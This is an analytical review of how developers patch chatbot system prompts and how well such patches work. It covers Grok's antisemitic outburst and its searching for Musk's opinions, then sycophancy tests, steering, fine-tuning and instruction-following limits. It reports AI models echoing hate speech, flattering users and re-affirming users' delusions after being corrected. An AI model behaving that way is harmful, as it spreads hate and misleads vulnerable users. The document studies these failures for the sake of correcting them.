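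xAI blamed a set of deprecated instructions, while many accounts blame the published line about politically incorrect claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a change to its system had unexpectedly brought back the instructions, which were live for 16 hours before it temporarily disabled the bot. To find the cause, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, testers remove one part of a system and check whether the fault disappears. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI identified this way. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "politically correct" people, another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

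According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce any leanings already in the thread, including hate speech. This is plausible because the thread is part of *x*, and a bot that copies the tone of a hateful thread will add to the hate.

The timing gives xAI's account some support. The line about politically incorrect claims had been in the published prompt for days before xAI noticed the antisemitic posts. On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed such claims, according to The Decoder, which mentions no second outbreak. The line therefore probably did not cause the posts on its own, though it may have made them more likely. The instructions were also deprecated, which implies that xAI had used them before. If they had not caused an outbreak then, something else in the prompt or the model must have changed since.

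An ablation by the developer is much better evidence than a comparison of dates, because the testers can change one line while keeping the weights and the thread the same. But xAI published no numbers, and its conclusion doesn't show whether one of the three instructions alone would have been enough. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test on the full prompt, because the main line xAI blamed never appeared in its repository.

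### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Users of Grok 4, which xAI released in the same month, noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's views before answering questions on controversial subjects. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts and cited his position in its reasoning. Several users got the same result, and others saw it with questions about abortion and immigration, but not with one about the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes these tests and reports that replacing "Who do you" with "Who should one" in the question about support produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

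Nothing in Grok 4's prompt told it to consult Musk. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his opinions as a guide to its own. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. The behaviour therefore came from what the model had learned, and xAI changed the prompt to correct it.

A repository edit dated 12 July shows the patch to the prompt for the "Ask Grok" feature. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reproduces the patch, which requires responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison, in *xAI*, quotes a longer version that xAI announced three days later, which adds an instruction to give Grok's own reasoned view if asked about such preferences.

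xAI left a comment beside an earlier version of the patch, saying that adopting Musk's public views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Developers rarely state so plainly that a prompt line is temporary. Whether training ever replaced it is unclear. A later prompt in the community collection elifuzz, which xAI has not confirmed, still has a version of the line, now with an explicit order not to search for Musk's beliefs when someone asks for a personal opinion on a contentious topic. The fix to the model may have failed or never arrived, or xAI may have kept the line as a precaution.

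Outsiders could check this patch more easily than most, because Grok displays its searches and anyone could repeat the questions. But xAI published no figures on how often Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before and after the change, and the reports at launch give only examples.

Grok 4 had a second problem that shows why removing a bad instruction may not undo all its effects. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that name. The instructions behind the original posts were gone by then, but the posts now appeared in search results and so became part of *x*. xAI patched this too, by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that line, presumably because the first version had left a gap.

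These patches can end up in other people's experiments. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in language models, uses Grok 4's deployed prompt as its neutral baseline. That prompt includes the identity patch and an instruction to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok that turn up in searches, so the baseline reflects Grok 4 after xAI's corrections.

### Replaying the old prompts

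The New York Times used xAI's published prompts for a more systematic test. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. If the reporters used the same model throughout, only the prompt changed, which removes most of the difficulties of the GPT-4o episode.

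| Prompt in use | What had changed | Examples of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | xAI had undone the unauthorised edit | Declined to say whether left or right had been more violent |
| 6 July | Grok could make "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | xAI rolled the prompt back after the antisemitic posts | Called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
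| 11 July | Grok was not to trust mainstream media blindly | Gave the number of genders as two |

Grok's answers moved right, then left, then right again as its prompt changed. The heise article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports a marked shift to the left immediately after the antisemitic posts and a reversal days later. A gradual drift in the model would be unlikely to follow the edits so closely. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which has none of these prompts, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

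The effects were less uniform than xAI may have wanted. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 shifts had been a coin toss, 21 or more would have gone right about 16% of the time, so the overall tilt could be chance. The pattern by subject is less likely to be chance, since the answers that moved right were mostly about government and the economy, while those that moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion. The Times took this as a sign that Musk's control over Grok's behaviour might be limited.

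A replay can't recover everything users saw. A current model given an old prompt may answer differently from the model that was live at the time. A replay of the published prompts also misses the worst hours of July, when Grok was running on an unpublished prompt. And a replay that uses survey questions gives Grok no hateful thread whose tone it could copy.

### How much one sentence can do

The May edit to Grok's prompt was apparently only a sentence or two, yet it changed replies to people who had asked about dogs and baseball, probably because of its scope. If Grok's version of the wording is right, the line applied to every question, related or not. The ban on goblins in Codex is just as strict, but it makes a difference only when the model would otherwise have mentioned a creature. A short line can therefore have a large effect when it always applies and the model can already follow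 it without further explanation. The prompt didn't have to explain the conspiracy theory to Grok, because that material was in its training text or on the web.

The effect of an instruction depends on the rest of the prompt and where the model is used, though. ChatGPT's instruction to match the user's vibe was nearly the same as Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of a post. OpenAI said its instruction was not to blame for ChatGPT's sycophancy, while xAI said its own was partly to blame for Grok's antisemitic posts. ChatGPT was matching one person's tone in a private conversation, whereas Grok was joining public threads, some of them hateful, and had also been told not to worry about offending people.

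The evidence is better for prompt lines that caused trouble than for lines that fixed it. When a bot suddenly brings up South Africa everywhere, a few dozen examples are convincing because the normal rate is close to zero. A fix usually makes a common behaviour rarer, and a few good answers after the edit show very little because the model gave some before it too. It's reasonable to believe that OpenAI's edit against flattery and xAI's line about Musk both helped, but neither came with the before-and-after rates needed to say by how much.

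### An unannounced change and a documented one

Prompt changes have not become consistently easier to track since xAI promised openness. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored chatbots higher the more they validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0. The mean through the API was 24.8 both times.

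The API serves as a comparison group here. Subtracting its change from the change on the web gives

$$(71.0 - 33.2) - (24.8 - 24.8) = 37.8$$

as an estimate of what the web product's own configuration did. If xAI had changed weights that both services shared, the API scores should have moved as well. But the web product may have differed in more than its prompt, for example in its search tools, and xAI may have given the two services different weights. The study found no documented version change. Its nearest thing to an explanation is a post that Musk shared on 7 November, which cited unnamed sources at xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The study calls the change a "silent patch", although the result was more validation of pseudo-science, so it's not a patch in the sense of a correction unless xAI had wanted to correct the earlier answers.

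*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a chatbot that helped people reflect on their careers in a research trial, and gives the full text of its prompts before and after a rewrite. The same model ran the same activities under both. The first prompt had the chatbot ask one question at a time, collect at least fifteen responses per session and avoid overdoing positive feedback. Participants found the chatbot repetitive, so the team rewrote the prompt to ask for replies of one or two sentences and "gently challenging" questions, and told the chatbot not to be "overly agreeable". The new prompt also had participants, instead of the chatbot, summarise the session at the end.

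The line against agreeableness may just be a stronger version of an old precaution, although it looks like a patch. The first prompt had already discouraged too much praise, and the complaint behind the rewrite was about repetition. The line's effect would be hard to isolate because the team changed many instructions at once and recruited different participants for the second study, so the paper treats differences in the chatbot's behaviour between the studies as descriptive. The team could have isolated the effect by randomly assigning participants, during the same weeks, to two prompts that differed only in that line.

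## How well corrective instructions work compared with other methods

Researchers can measure the effect of a corrective instruction by giving a model the same messages with and without it and scoring the answers. A product's users rarely see such a controlled comparison between an old prompt and a new one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test corrective instructions on one of the most serious kinds of sycophancy, in which a chatbot confirms a user's delusional beliefs. They write 16 simulated conversations and run each one ten times on each of eight models, for 1,280 runs per prompt. An instruction against excessive agreement reduces confirmation of the beliefs by 75%. Adding a step in which the model reviews its own answer increases the reduction to 78%.

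### Three-quarters of what?

Both figures are relative reductions, which mean little without the baseline, the rate before anyone adds the instruction. If $r_0$ is the baseline, the rate under the instruction is

$$r_1 = (1 - 0.75)\, r_0$$

If a correction cuts the rate by three quarters, a model that confirmed users' delusional beliefs in 80% of conversations would still do so in 20%, which is far too often for someone who is losing touch with reality. The same reduction would take a model that started at 4% down to 1%.

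Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports OpenAI's figure that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. That is a drop of more than 8.5 percentage points, or more than 58% in relative terms. But GPT-5 was a new model with new weights, so the figures don't show what a prompt could have done. A prompt tested on different questions and from a different baseline might show a larger relative drop without being the better method.

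In the invented test, the self-review step may have added nothing. It lowers the share of confirmations that survive from 25% to 22%. Even if the models had confirmed the beliefs every time without an instruction, the gap between the two versions would be only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. With a lower baseline, the evidence for the extra step gets weaker. (Comparing the same scenarios pair by pair could make the test more sensitive.)

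An average over eight models can also hide a model that ignores the instruction. Results for single scenarios don't help much, because each model runs each scenario only ten times. If a model confirms a belief in five of ten runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A model's average across all 16 scenarios is more reliable, but running the same scenarios more times wouldn't reveal much about how the model responds to other delusions.

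Simulated conversations make this kind of comparison fair because every model faces the same user. However, the results are less informative about real people, who may return to a belief for weeks and supply personal details that no scenario contains. Scenarios written to provoke a fault also don't show how the same instruction affects ordinary chats, where it might make a model doubt a true story just because it sounds odd.

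Whether a correction appears to work also depends on when in the conversation researchers score it. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried several corrections in the middle of simulated conversations about delusions, mostly with Claude Haiku 5.5. One told the model at the fourth turn to be honest, and another told it that its engagement had made the user more confident. After each correction, the model pushed back explicitly, but it returned to affirming the claims within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the original line of conversation. Scoring only the next reply would therefore count these corrections as successes, even though they had failed by the end of the conversation.

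Luthra's samples were small. The effect of a line in the system prompt may also last longer than that of the intervention Luthra tested, because the line is in place before the model has agreed to anything. A single-turn test can't establish this, so developers who want to know whether a patch works should score late turns as well as early ones.

### What the scorer counts

Definitions of sycophancy also differ between tests. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested a plain model, the model with static guardrails, and its own system, which adjusts restrictions dynamically. It used 437 scenarios based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An answer counted as sycophantic if it agreed with the user's false claim, called a clear factual matter "nuanced", used irrelevant edge cases to give a false premise partial credit, or opened with affirmation so strong that someone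 looking for confirmation would feel validated before reaching the correction.

The last criterion greatly affects how patches score. A ban on opening with praise could improve a model's score on this test even if the model corrected the same number of errors as before. The same ban might not change the score on a test that counts only agreement with false claims, and both results would be accurate.

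Guardrails can also cause new failures. The model with static guardrails failed a scenario about the cost per question that the plain model passed, a case *The Silicon Mirror* classifies under ambiguity. One scenario out of 437 is little cause for concern, but a developer who looked only at the total would miss it.

User ratings wouldn't settle whether an instruction to stop flattering users works. Tom's Guide describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in which 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. An instruction that reduces flattery could therefore lower a product's ratings.

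The wording of the instruction also matters, so a measured relative reduction applies only to the wording tested. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses two system messages as baselines, adding them to otherwise unchanged test prompts. The "reflective" message tells the model to try not to be overly agreeable, to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and to "gently point that out" if something seems wrong. The "assertive" message tells it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and includes the sentence "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back."

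A good assistant should give way when a user who pushes back has found a mistake, but not when the user is only applying pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy can make a model worse at giving way when the user is right.

A little algebra shows why a test needs both kinds of pushback. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first, *c* the share of those correct answers that it abandons under pressure, and *u* the share of its wrong answers that it fixes when the user offers a valid correction. Its accuracy at the end is

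$$A = a(1 - c) + (1 - a)\,u$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an instruction reduces the share of right answers a model abandons when a user objects (*c*) from 25% to 5%, but also reduces the share of wrong answers it corrects (*u*) from 60% to 20%. If 80% of the model's initial answers are right, the instruction raises its final accuracy from 72% to 80%. If only 50% are right, the instruction lowers its final accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of two-thirds. The same instruction could therefore help with school arithmetic and do harm on obscure medical questions, but it would appear to succeed on both in a test where the user is always wrong.

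### Steering the activations

A prompt works through text, and the model may weigh that text too lightly. Activation steering intervenes in the computation itself. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. To steer a model away from flattery, a researcher can run it on many flattering answers and many plain ones, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

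$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{h}_{\text{plain}}$$

The resulting vector *v* points from plain answers towards flattering ones. While the model writes, software subtracts a multiple of it from the activations *h* at that layer:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the effect, which the researcher can switch off by setting α to zero. The weights *w* and the system prompt *s* don't change.

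In this simple form, the method subtracts the same vector whether or not the model was about to flatter anyone. Suppose flattering answers average 5 on a scale along *v* and plain answers average 1. With α = 1, the method subtracts 4, which moves a typical flattering answer to 1, as intended, but also moves a typical plain answer to −3, a value the model may rarely have reached in training. If α is large enough, the text tends to become repetitive or incoherent.

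A researcher can look for a suitable direction with a sparse autoencoder instead of collecting examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. People or language models label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. In principle, the researcher could then find a direction labelled as flattery and reduce its strength.

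Steering requires access to the model's activations. The company that runs the model has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model, but a programmer who uses a commercial API usually doesn't. Most firms that build on someone else's model therefore have to choose between prompting and whatever fine-tuning the supplier offers.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on one test

*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) put these methods on the same benchmark, using two small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Each method has to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model then gives each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for whether the concept is there (*C*), whether the answer still does what the user asked (*I*) and whether it reads fluently (*F*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

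$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that is perfectly fluent and full of the concept but doesn't address the request scores 0. This is a sensible way to score steering, since it's easy to force a concept into a text by ruining the text.

In *AxBench*, prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did badly, and even simple steering vectors beat them. This is encouraging for anyone correcting a model, because prompting also takes the least effort. But *AxBench* rewards adding a concept, and one of its templates asks for a response with elements of the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A corrective instruction almost always asks for less of something, and prompting may work less well for stopping a model from mentioning goblins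 than for making it mention them.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders has since come under challenge. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark did not do the method full justice. When they selected and labelled the dictionary entries with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix *W* alone and learns a small correction to it:

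$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* and *A* are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, training sets 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, which seems right. It suggests that the dictionary contained useful directions but *AxBench* picked the wrong ones or labelled them poorly. However, prompting had scored higher than fine-tuning in the original comparison, so matching LoRA doesn't show that the method matches prompting. The supervised procedure also needs labelled examples, and avoiding that need is one attraction of a ready-made dictionary.

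These results concern adding concepts to small models. Larger models generally follow instructions better, so prompting could well have a bigger advantage in a commercial product. For removing a habit such as flattery, the *AxBench* ranking is little more than a reason to try a prompt first.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

A developer who has found a prompt that works can use context distillation to keep its effect without the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced the method to make a model behave as if it had just read a long series of example conversations with a helpful assistant, without including them in the prompt every time.

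For a patch, the procedure would go like this. The developer takes the line against flattery and a large, varied set of user messages. The original model answers each message with the line in place, and the developer records its answers, or better, the probability it gives to each possible next token. Then the developer removes the line and trains a copy of the model to produce the same probabilities from the user's message alone. If $w_0$ stands for the original weights, training looks for new weights *w* that minimise

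$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p(y \mid s, x; w_0) \,\|\, p(y \mid x; w) \big) \right]$$

The symbol $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match.

Context distillation trains a copy of a model to behave without a prompt as the original does with it. The invented model introduced at the start opened 30 answers in 100 with a compliment, but only 2 in 100 under a patch, so the copy's target is 2 in 100. Measured only by whether an answer opens with a compliment, the copy's divergence from the patched original is about 0.28 before training. It falls to about 0.01 once the copy reaches 5 in 100 without the patch, which leaves little pressure to go further. The method also copies a prompt's failures, including any tendency to resist valid corrections.

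Askell and colleagues found that the distilled model did about as well on their evaluations as the prompted model. But their prompt described a general character, whereas a product's system prompt contains much that shouldn't be trained into the weights, such as the current date, which changes daily. A developer would have to distil only the corrective lines and test the resulting model with the rest of the prompt restored.

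The choice of messages also matters. If they are all requests for feedback on poems, the copy may become candid about poems but keep flattering people about their business plans.

In context distillation, a model produces examples with a prompt in place, and a copy of the model learns from them without the prompt, so the behaviour has to go into the weights. This is close to the reverse of inoculation prompting, which keeps a prompt in place during training so that the behaviour stays tied to it. OpenAI may have trained the goblins into its model this way by accident, if it reused Nerdy answers as training examples without the Nerdy prompt.

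In Breunig's cycle, a developer patches a prompt and then trains the fix into the next model. That training could use context distillation, new example answers or a corrected reward signal. The published prompts contain no evidence of which method Anthropic uses.

### Shorter, less flattering and less accurate

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone on 29 October 2026, aiming for more concise answers and less "excessively flattering language", according to Tom's Guide. The update applied to the Free and Go plans and to people who use ChatGPT without an account. Those plans have run on GPT-6 Luna since 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers get the updated version only after they reach their message limit.

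OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card compares the new version with the one from 7 October. Infobae (2026) reports that factual errors rose on all six of the company's measures, though they stayed below those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. The addendum shows the error rates only in a chart, but it gives numbers for health questions.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
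|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The largest loss is on the hard questions, where the score fell by about 16%. The Consensus score fell by only 1.7 points, but this increased its shortfall from a perfect score by a third, from 5.0 to 6.7. Most of these differences have no reported margin of error. For MentalHealthBench, Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's was similar and the two are independent, the drop of 3.05 points is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real.

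Answers got about 12% shorter, which leaves less room for the points that graders look for, but the main HealthBench score already adjusts for length, so brevity is unlikely to explain the lower score. It is an even worse explanation for the increase in factual errors if OpenAI counted answers with at least one mistake, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains an error 18.2% of the time, and an answer 12% shorter contains one 16.2% of the time. For the rate to rise on that measure, individual claims must have become less reliable. If OpenAI counted errors per claim instead, the rate might have risen only because the new version dropped easy, safe statements and kept the risky ones.

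OpenAI changed two things at once, so the figures can't separate the effect of brevity from the effect of less flattery. Separating them would require comparing four versions of the model: one with neither change, one with only brevity, one with only less flattery, and one with both.

The public has fairly detailed figures on what got worse with OpenAI's update, but none on whether it reduced flattery as intended. According to Infobae, the German site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update includes no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery.

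Neither report explains how OpenAI made the change. OpenAI seems more likely to have changed the weights than the system prompt, because it gave the version its own date, reran its health tests and classified the version's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry under its safety framework, which would be a lot of work for a few lines of text. OpenAI also sometimes says when it has edited a prompt. In January it called a similar change to GPT-5.2 Instant a "Personality System Prompt Update". This evidence is circumstantial, so the Luna update should not count as a measured drawback of either retraining or prompting until OpenAI says which it used.

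A change of style does not have to reduce accuracy. In August, OpenAI reported an internal test that put financial, medical and legal questions to two new models and to the older GPT-5.5 Instant. Compared with the older model, GPT-5.6 Luna made at least one factual error in 62% fewer answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68% fewer. These are relative figures, so the 62% could describe a fall from 50% to 19% or from 5% to 2%. The update also aimed for a more consistent tone. But training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. It seems that changing a model's style in either direction can disturb other things, and that developers have to check each time.

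### Choosing a method

Patching the system prompt is a sensible first try, unless the fault mainly affects people who use the model without the product's prompt. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except for the interval for Luna. Luna is listed separately because the correction method is unknown.

| Method | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt | Hours | Only requests that include the line | Delete the line | OpenAI and xAI gave no figures for their patches to ChatGPT, Codex and Grok |
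| Activation steering | Hours to days, once someone has found a vector | Only where the operator can change the activations | Set the strength to zero | *AxBench* scores combine lost fluency and relevance with success at adding a concept |
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | Days to weeks | Everyone who uses the new weights | Restore the old weights or detach the LoRA correction | Habits can spread beyond the training prompt, as in Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment |
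| Context distillation | Days to weeks, after finding a prompt that works | Everyone who uses the new weights | Restore the old weights | Askell and colleagues found results close to those of the prompt; no figures for product patches |
| GPT-6 Luna update, method unknown | 22 days after the previous version | Free, Go and logged-out users; Plus and Pro as a fallback | Restore the 7 October version | More factual errors on six measures; HealthBench down from 50.4 to 48.2 |

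## Where corrective instructions fail or cause new problems

A model may ignore a corrective instruction, fail to apply it when there are many other rules, or follow it so thoroughly that something else gets worse. Researchers have measured all of these failures, though often on small models or artificial tasks, and some of the best-known results no longer hold for newer models.

### Naming the forbidden word

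A prohibition usually has to name what it forbids, and people told "don't think of a pink elephant" think of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses this image for the problem of a developer who wants a chatbot to avoid one subject and discuss another instead. Prompting a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model worked less well than fine-tuning it on critiques and revisions of answers, which brought it level with GPT-4. The comparison showed that small models of the time followed such prompts poorly, but not whether naming the forbidden subject made the problem worse.

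Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested that directly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The test used 2,500 questions with one obvious single-word answer, such as the capital of France. The model answered each question with and without an order not to use that word. If $P_0$ is the word's probability without the ban, the chance that the model breaks the ban roughly follows

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

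The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers where $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. A ban therefore fails most often where the model would be most likely to use the word without it, but it also helps most there. When Rana's averages are weighted by the number of questions, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points in the highest group and raised it by less than one point in the lowest.

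Naming a word in a ban seems to backfire mainly when the model was unlikely to use it anyway, which is a reason not to ban words as a precaution. The ban made the word more likely in about 16% of the 2,500 questions, and some of those increases may be rounding noise. The answers were also only one word long, whereas in an ordinary chat the model can talk about something else.

Rana corrected several errors in the paper's first version and reran every experiment, so older summaries of it are unreliable. *Don't Think of the White Bear*, a 2025 study of the same rebound effect, measured word probabilities instead of written answers, so its results are hard to apply to a product. Larger models seem to follow a single ban well. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time and commas 100% of the time, and included required keywords 98% of the time.

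### Asking for something else instead

Prompt-writing guides often recommend saying what the model should do rather than what it should not do. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) replaces "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each, and reserves prohibitions for hard limits such as not inventing citations. This advice is sensible, but the new version is also much more specific, so any improvement could come from either the positive wording or the added detail.

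*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes a physics chatbot meant to question students without revealing whether their answers were right. Its developers gave it a list of praise phrases it must never use, and praise increased. They then replaced the list with a few permitted openers and a principle that the reply to a correct answer must be indistinguishable from the reply to a wrong one. None of 16 test replies contained praise after this change. With so few replies, the true rate of praise could still be as high as 17%. The permitted openers might also have been enough without the principle.

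*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) separates some of these factors by testing six wordings of instructions that require an exact count. One "avoid" wording scored 20.5 points below the positive version, but another scored about the same. Keeping the instruction positive and only moving its key word towards the end lowered compliance by 18.2 points. Awkward sentence structure may therefore explain most of the apparent penalty for negative wording.

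*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared four wordings of one rule on current models. Programming agents load a project's instruction file at the start of every session, and the researchers added the rule to the end of that file in 86 tasks. The rule required a marker comment in every function the agent added or changed. They wrote it as a plain order, an order with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."), and ran each version three times. The table gives the share of sessions in which every function had the comment.

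| Model | Order | Order with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The prohibition did far worse than the command with Sonnet 5, but with Opus 5 the gap was small enough to be chance. The result may not apply to a ban on flattery, because such a ban asks the model to leave something out, while "never do this without that" is an indirect way of asking it to do something. Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one sentence per style.

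Their experiment is a better test of another popular remedy, explaining the rule. Telling the models that an audit system relies on the marker made no difference to Opus 5's results, improved gpt-oss-120b's and worsened Sonnet 5's. Developers who add reasons to their patches should therefore check the effect on each model they use.

Whether anyone can check a rule may matter more than whether it is positive. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* coded all 17,930 turns of users' conversations with the career chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. The second prompt limited replies to two sentences, and 72% of them complied. It also told the chatbot not to be overly agreeable, but the chatbot praised, approved or reassured in 51.7% of its turns, or roughly a third if brief markers like "Great" are excluded. The prompt also asked for gently challenging questions, but the chatbot challenged people in 1.2%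 of turns, about the same as under the first prompt, which hadn't asked for any.

This is a rare measurement of a corrective line in real use, and the line worked badly. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and no group used the second prompt with that line removed, so the rate could have been even higher without it. But asking for a challenge is positive wording, in that it tells the model what to do rather than what to avoid, and it failed too. A developer might do better with something countable, such as "name one risk in the user's plan before the session ends", although the researchers didn't test this.

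### How many rules a prompt can hold

A long system prompt may contain more instructions than a model can follow at once. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested 20 models with IFScale, which asks for a business report that has to include up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them, and models tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list.

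That limit has since risen considerably. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from May 2026. Three of the original models produced almost the same curves as before, but newer models included all 500 words, so Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on a 5,000-word list, while DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half of a 2,000-word list. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems and hasn't yet published a formal paper, but its replication of the old results makes the new ones more believable.

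However, including a word is an easy instruction. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with one to twelve rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs or making sentences steadily longer. GPT-5.5 was again the best, but when given seven rules, it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

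The same model can therefore handle 5,000 rules of one kind but fewer than seven of another. A rule that requires a word needs no more attention once the model has written that word, whereas a rule about the number of sentences applies until the answer ends. In Vasileva's test, rules about structure lost twice as much of their initial success rate per added rule as rules about words did. A ban on a particular letter was among the few rules that other rules hardly affected, which suggests that patches banning single words may also hold up as rules are added.

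The results also depend on whether the researchers count the rules a model follows or the answers that follow every rule. If a model follows each of *k* rules with probability *q*, and failures are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

$$P(\text{all } k) = q^k$$

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If compliance with each rule is independent, the 24% result corresponds to following each rule about 96.5% of the time. A developer might accept that rate for style rules but not for a rule about suicide or customers' money.

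Most rules in a long system prompt don't apply to any given answer. Anthropic's instructions about drawing a well-known hedgehog apply only when someone asks for a picture. The 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected contain about 12 forceful lines each. If all 12 applied to an answer and the model followed each 99% of the time, 89% of answers would follow all of them.

Tests on realistic prompts are less encouraging. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from actual AI agents, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each, and found that performance generally fell as length or the number of constraints increased. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, reports that the best models followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. The leaked Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined are about twelve times as long as the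 average *AGENTIF* instruction, but the models tested in *AGENTIF* are more than a year old.

A long prompt can still correct a model. Murray and colleagues repeated their automated search for quirks in Claude models with Anthropic's published prompts added, and found far fewer quirks, though some remained. The lines describing the intended behaviour may have caused the drop, or the extra text before the question may have suppressed some quirks by itself.

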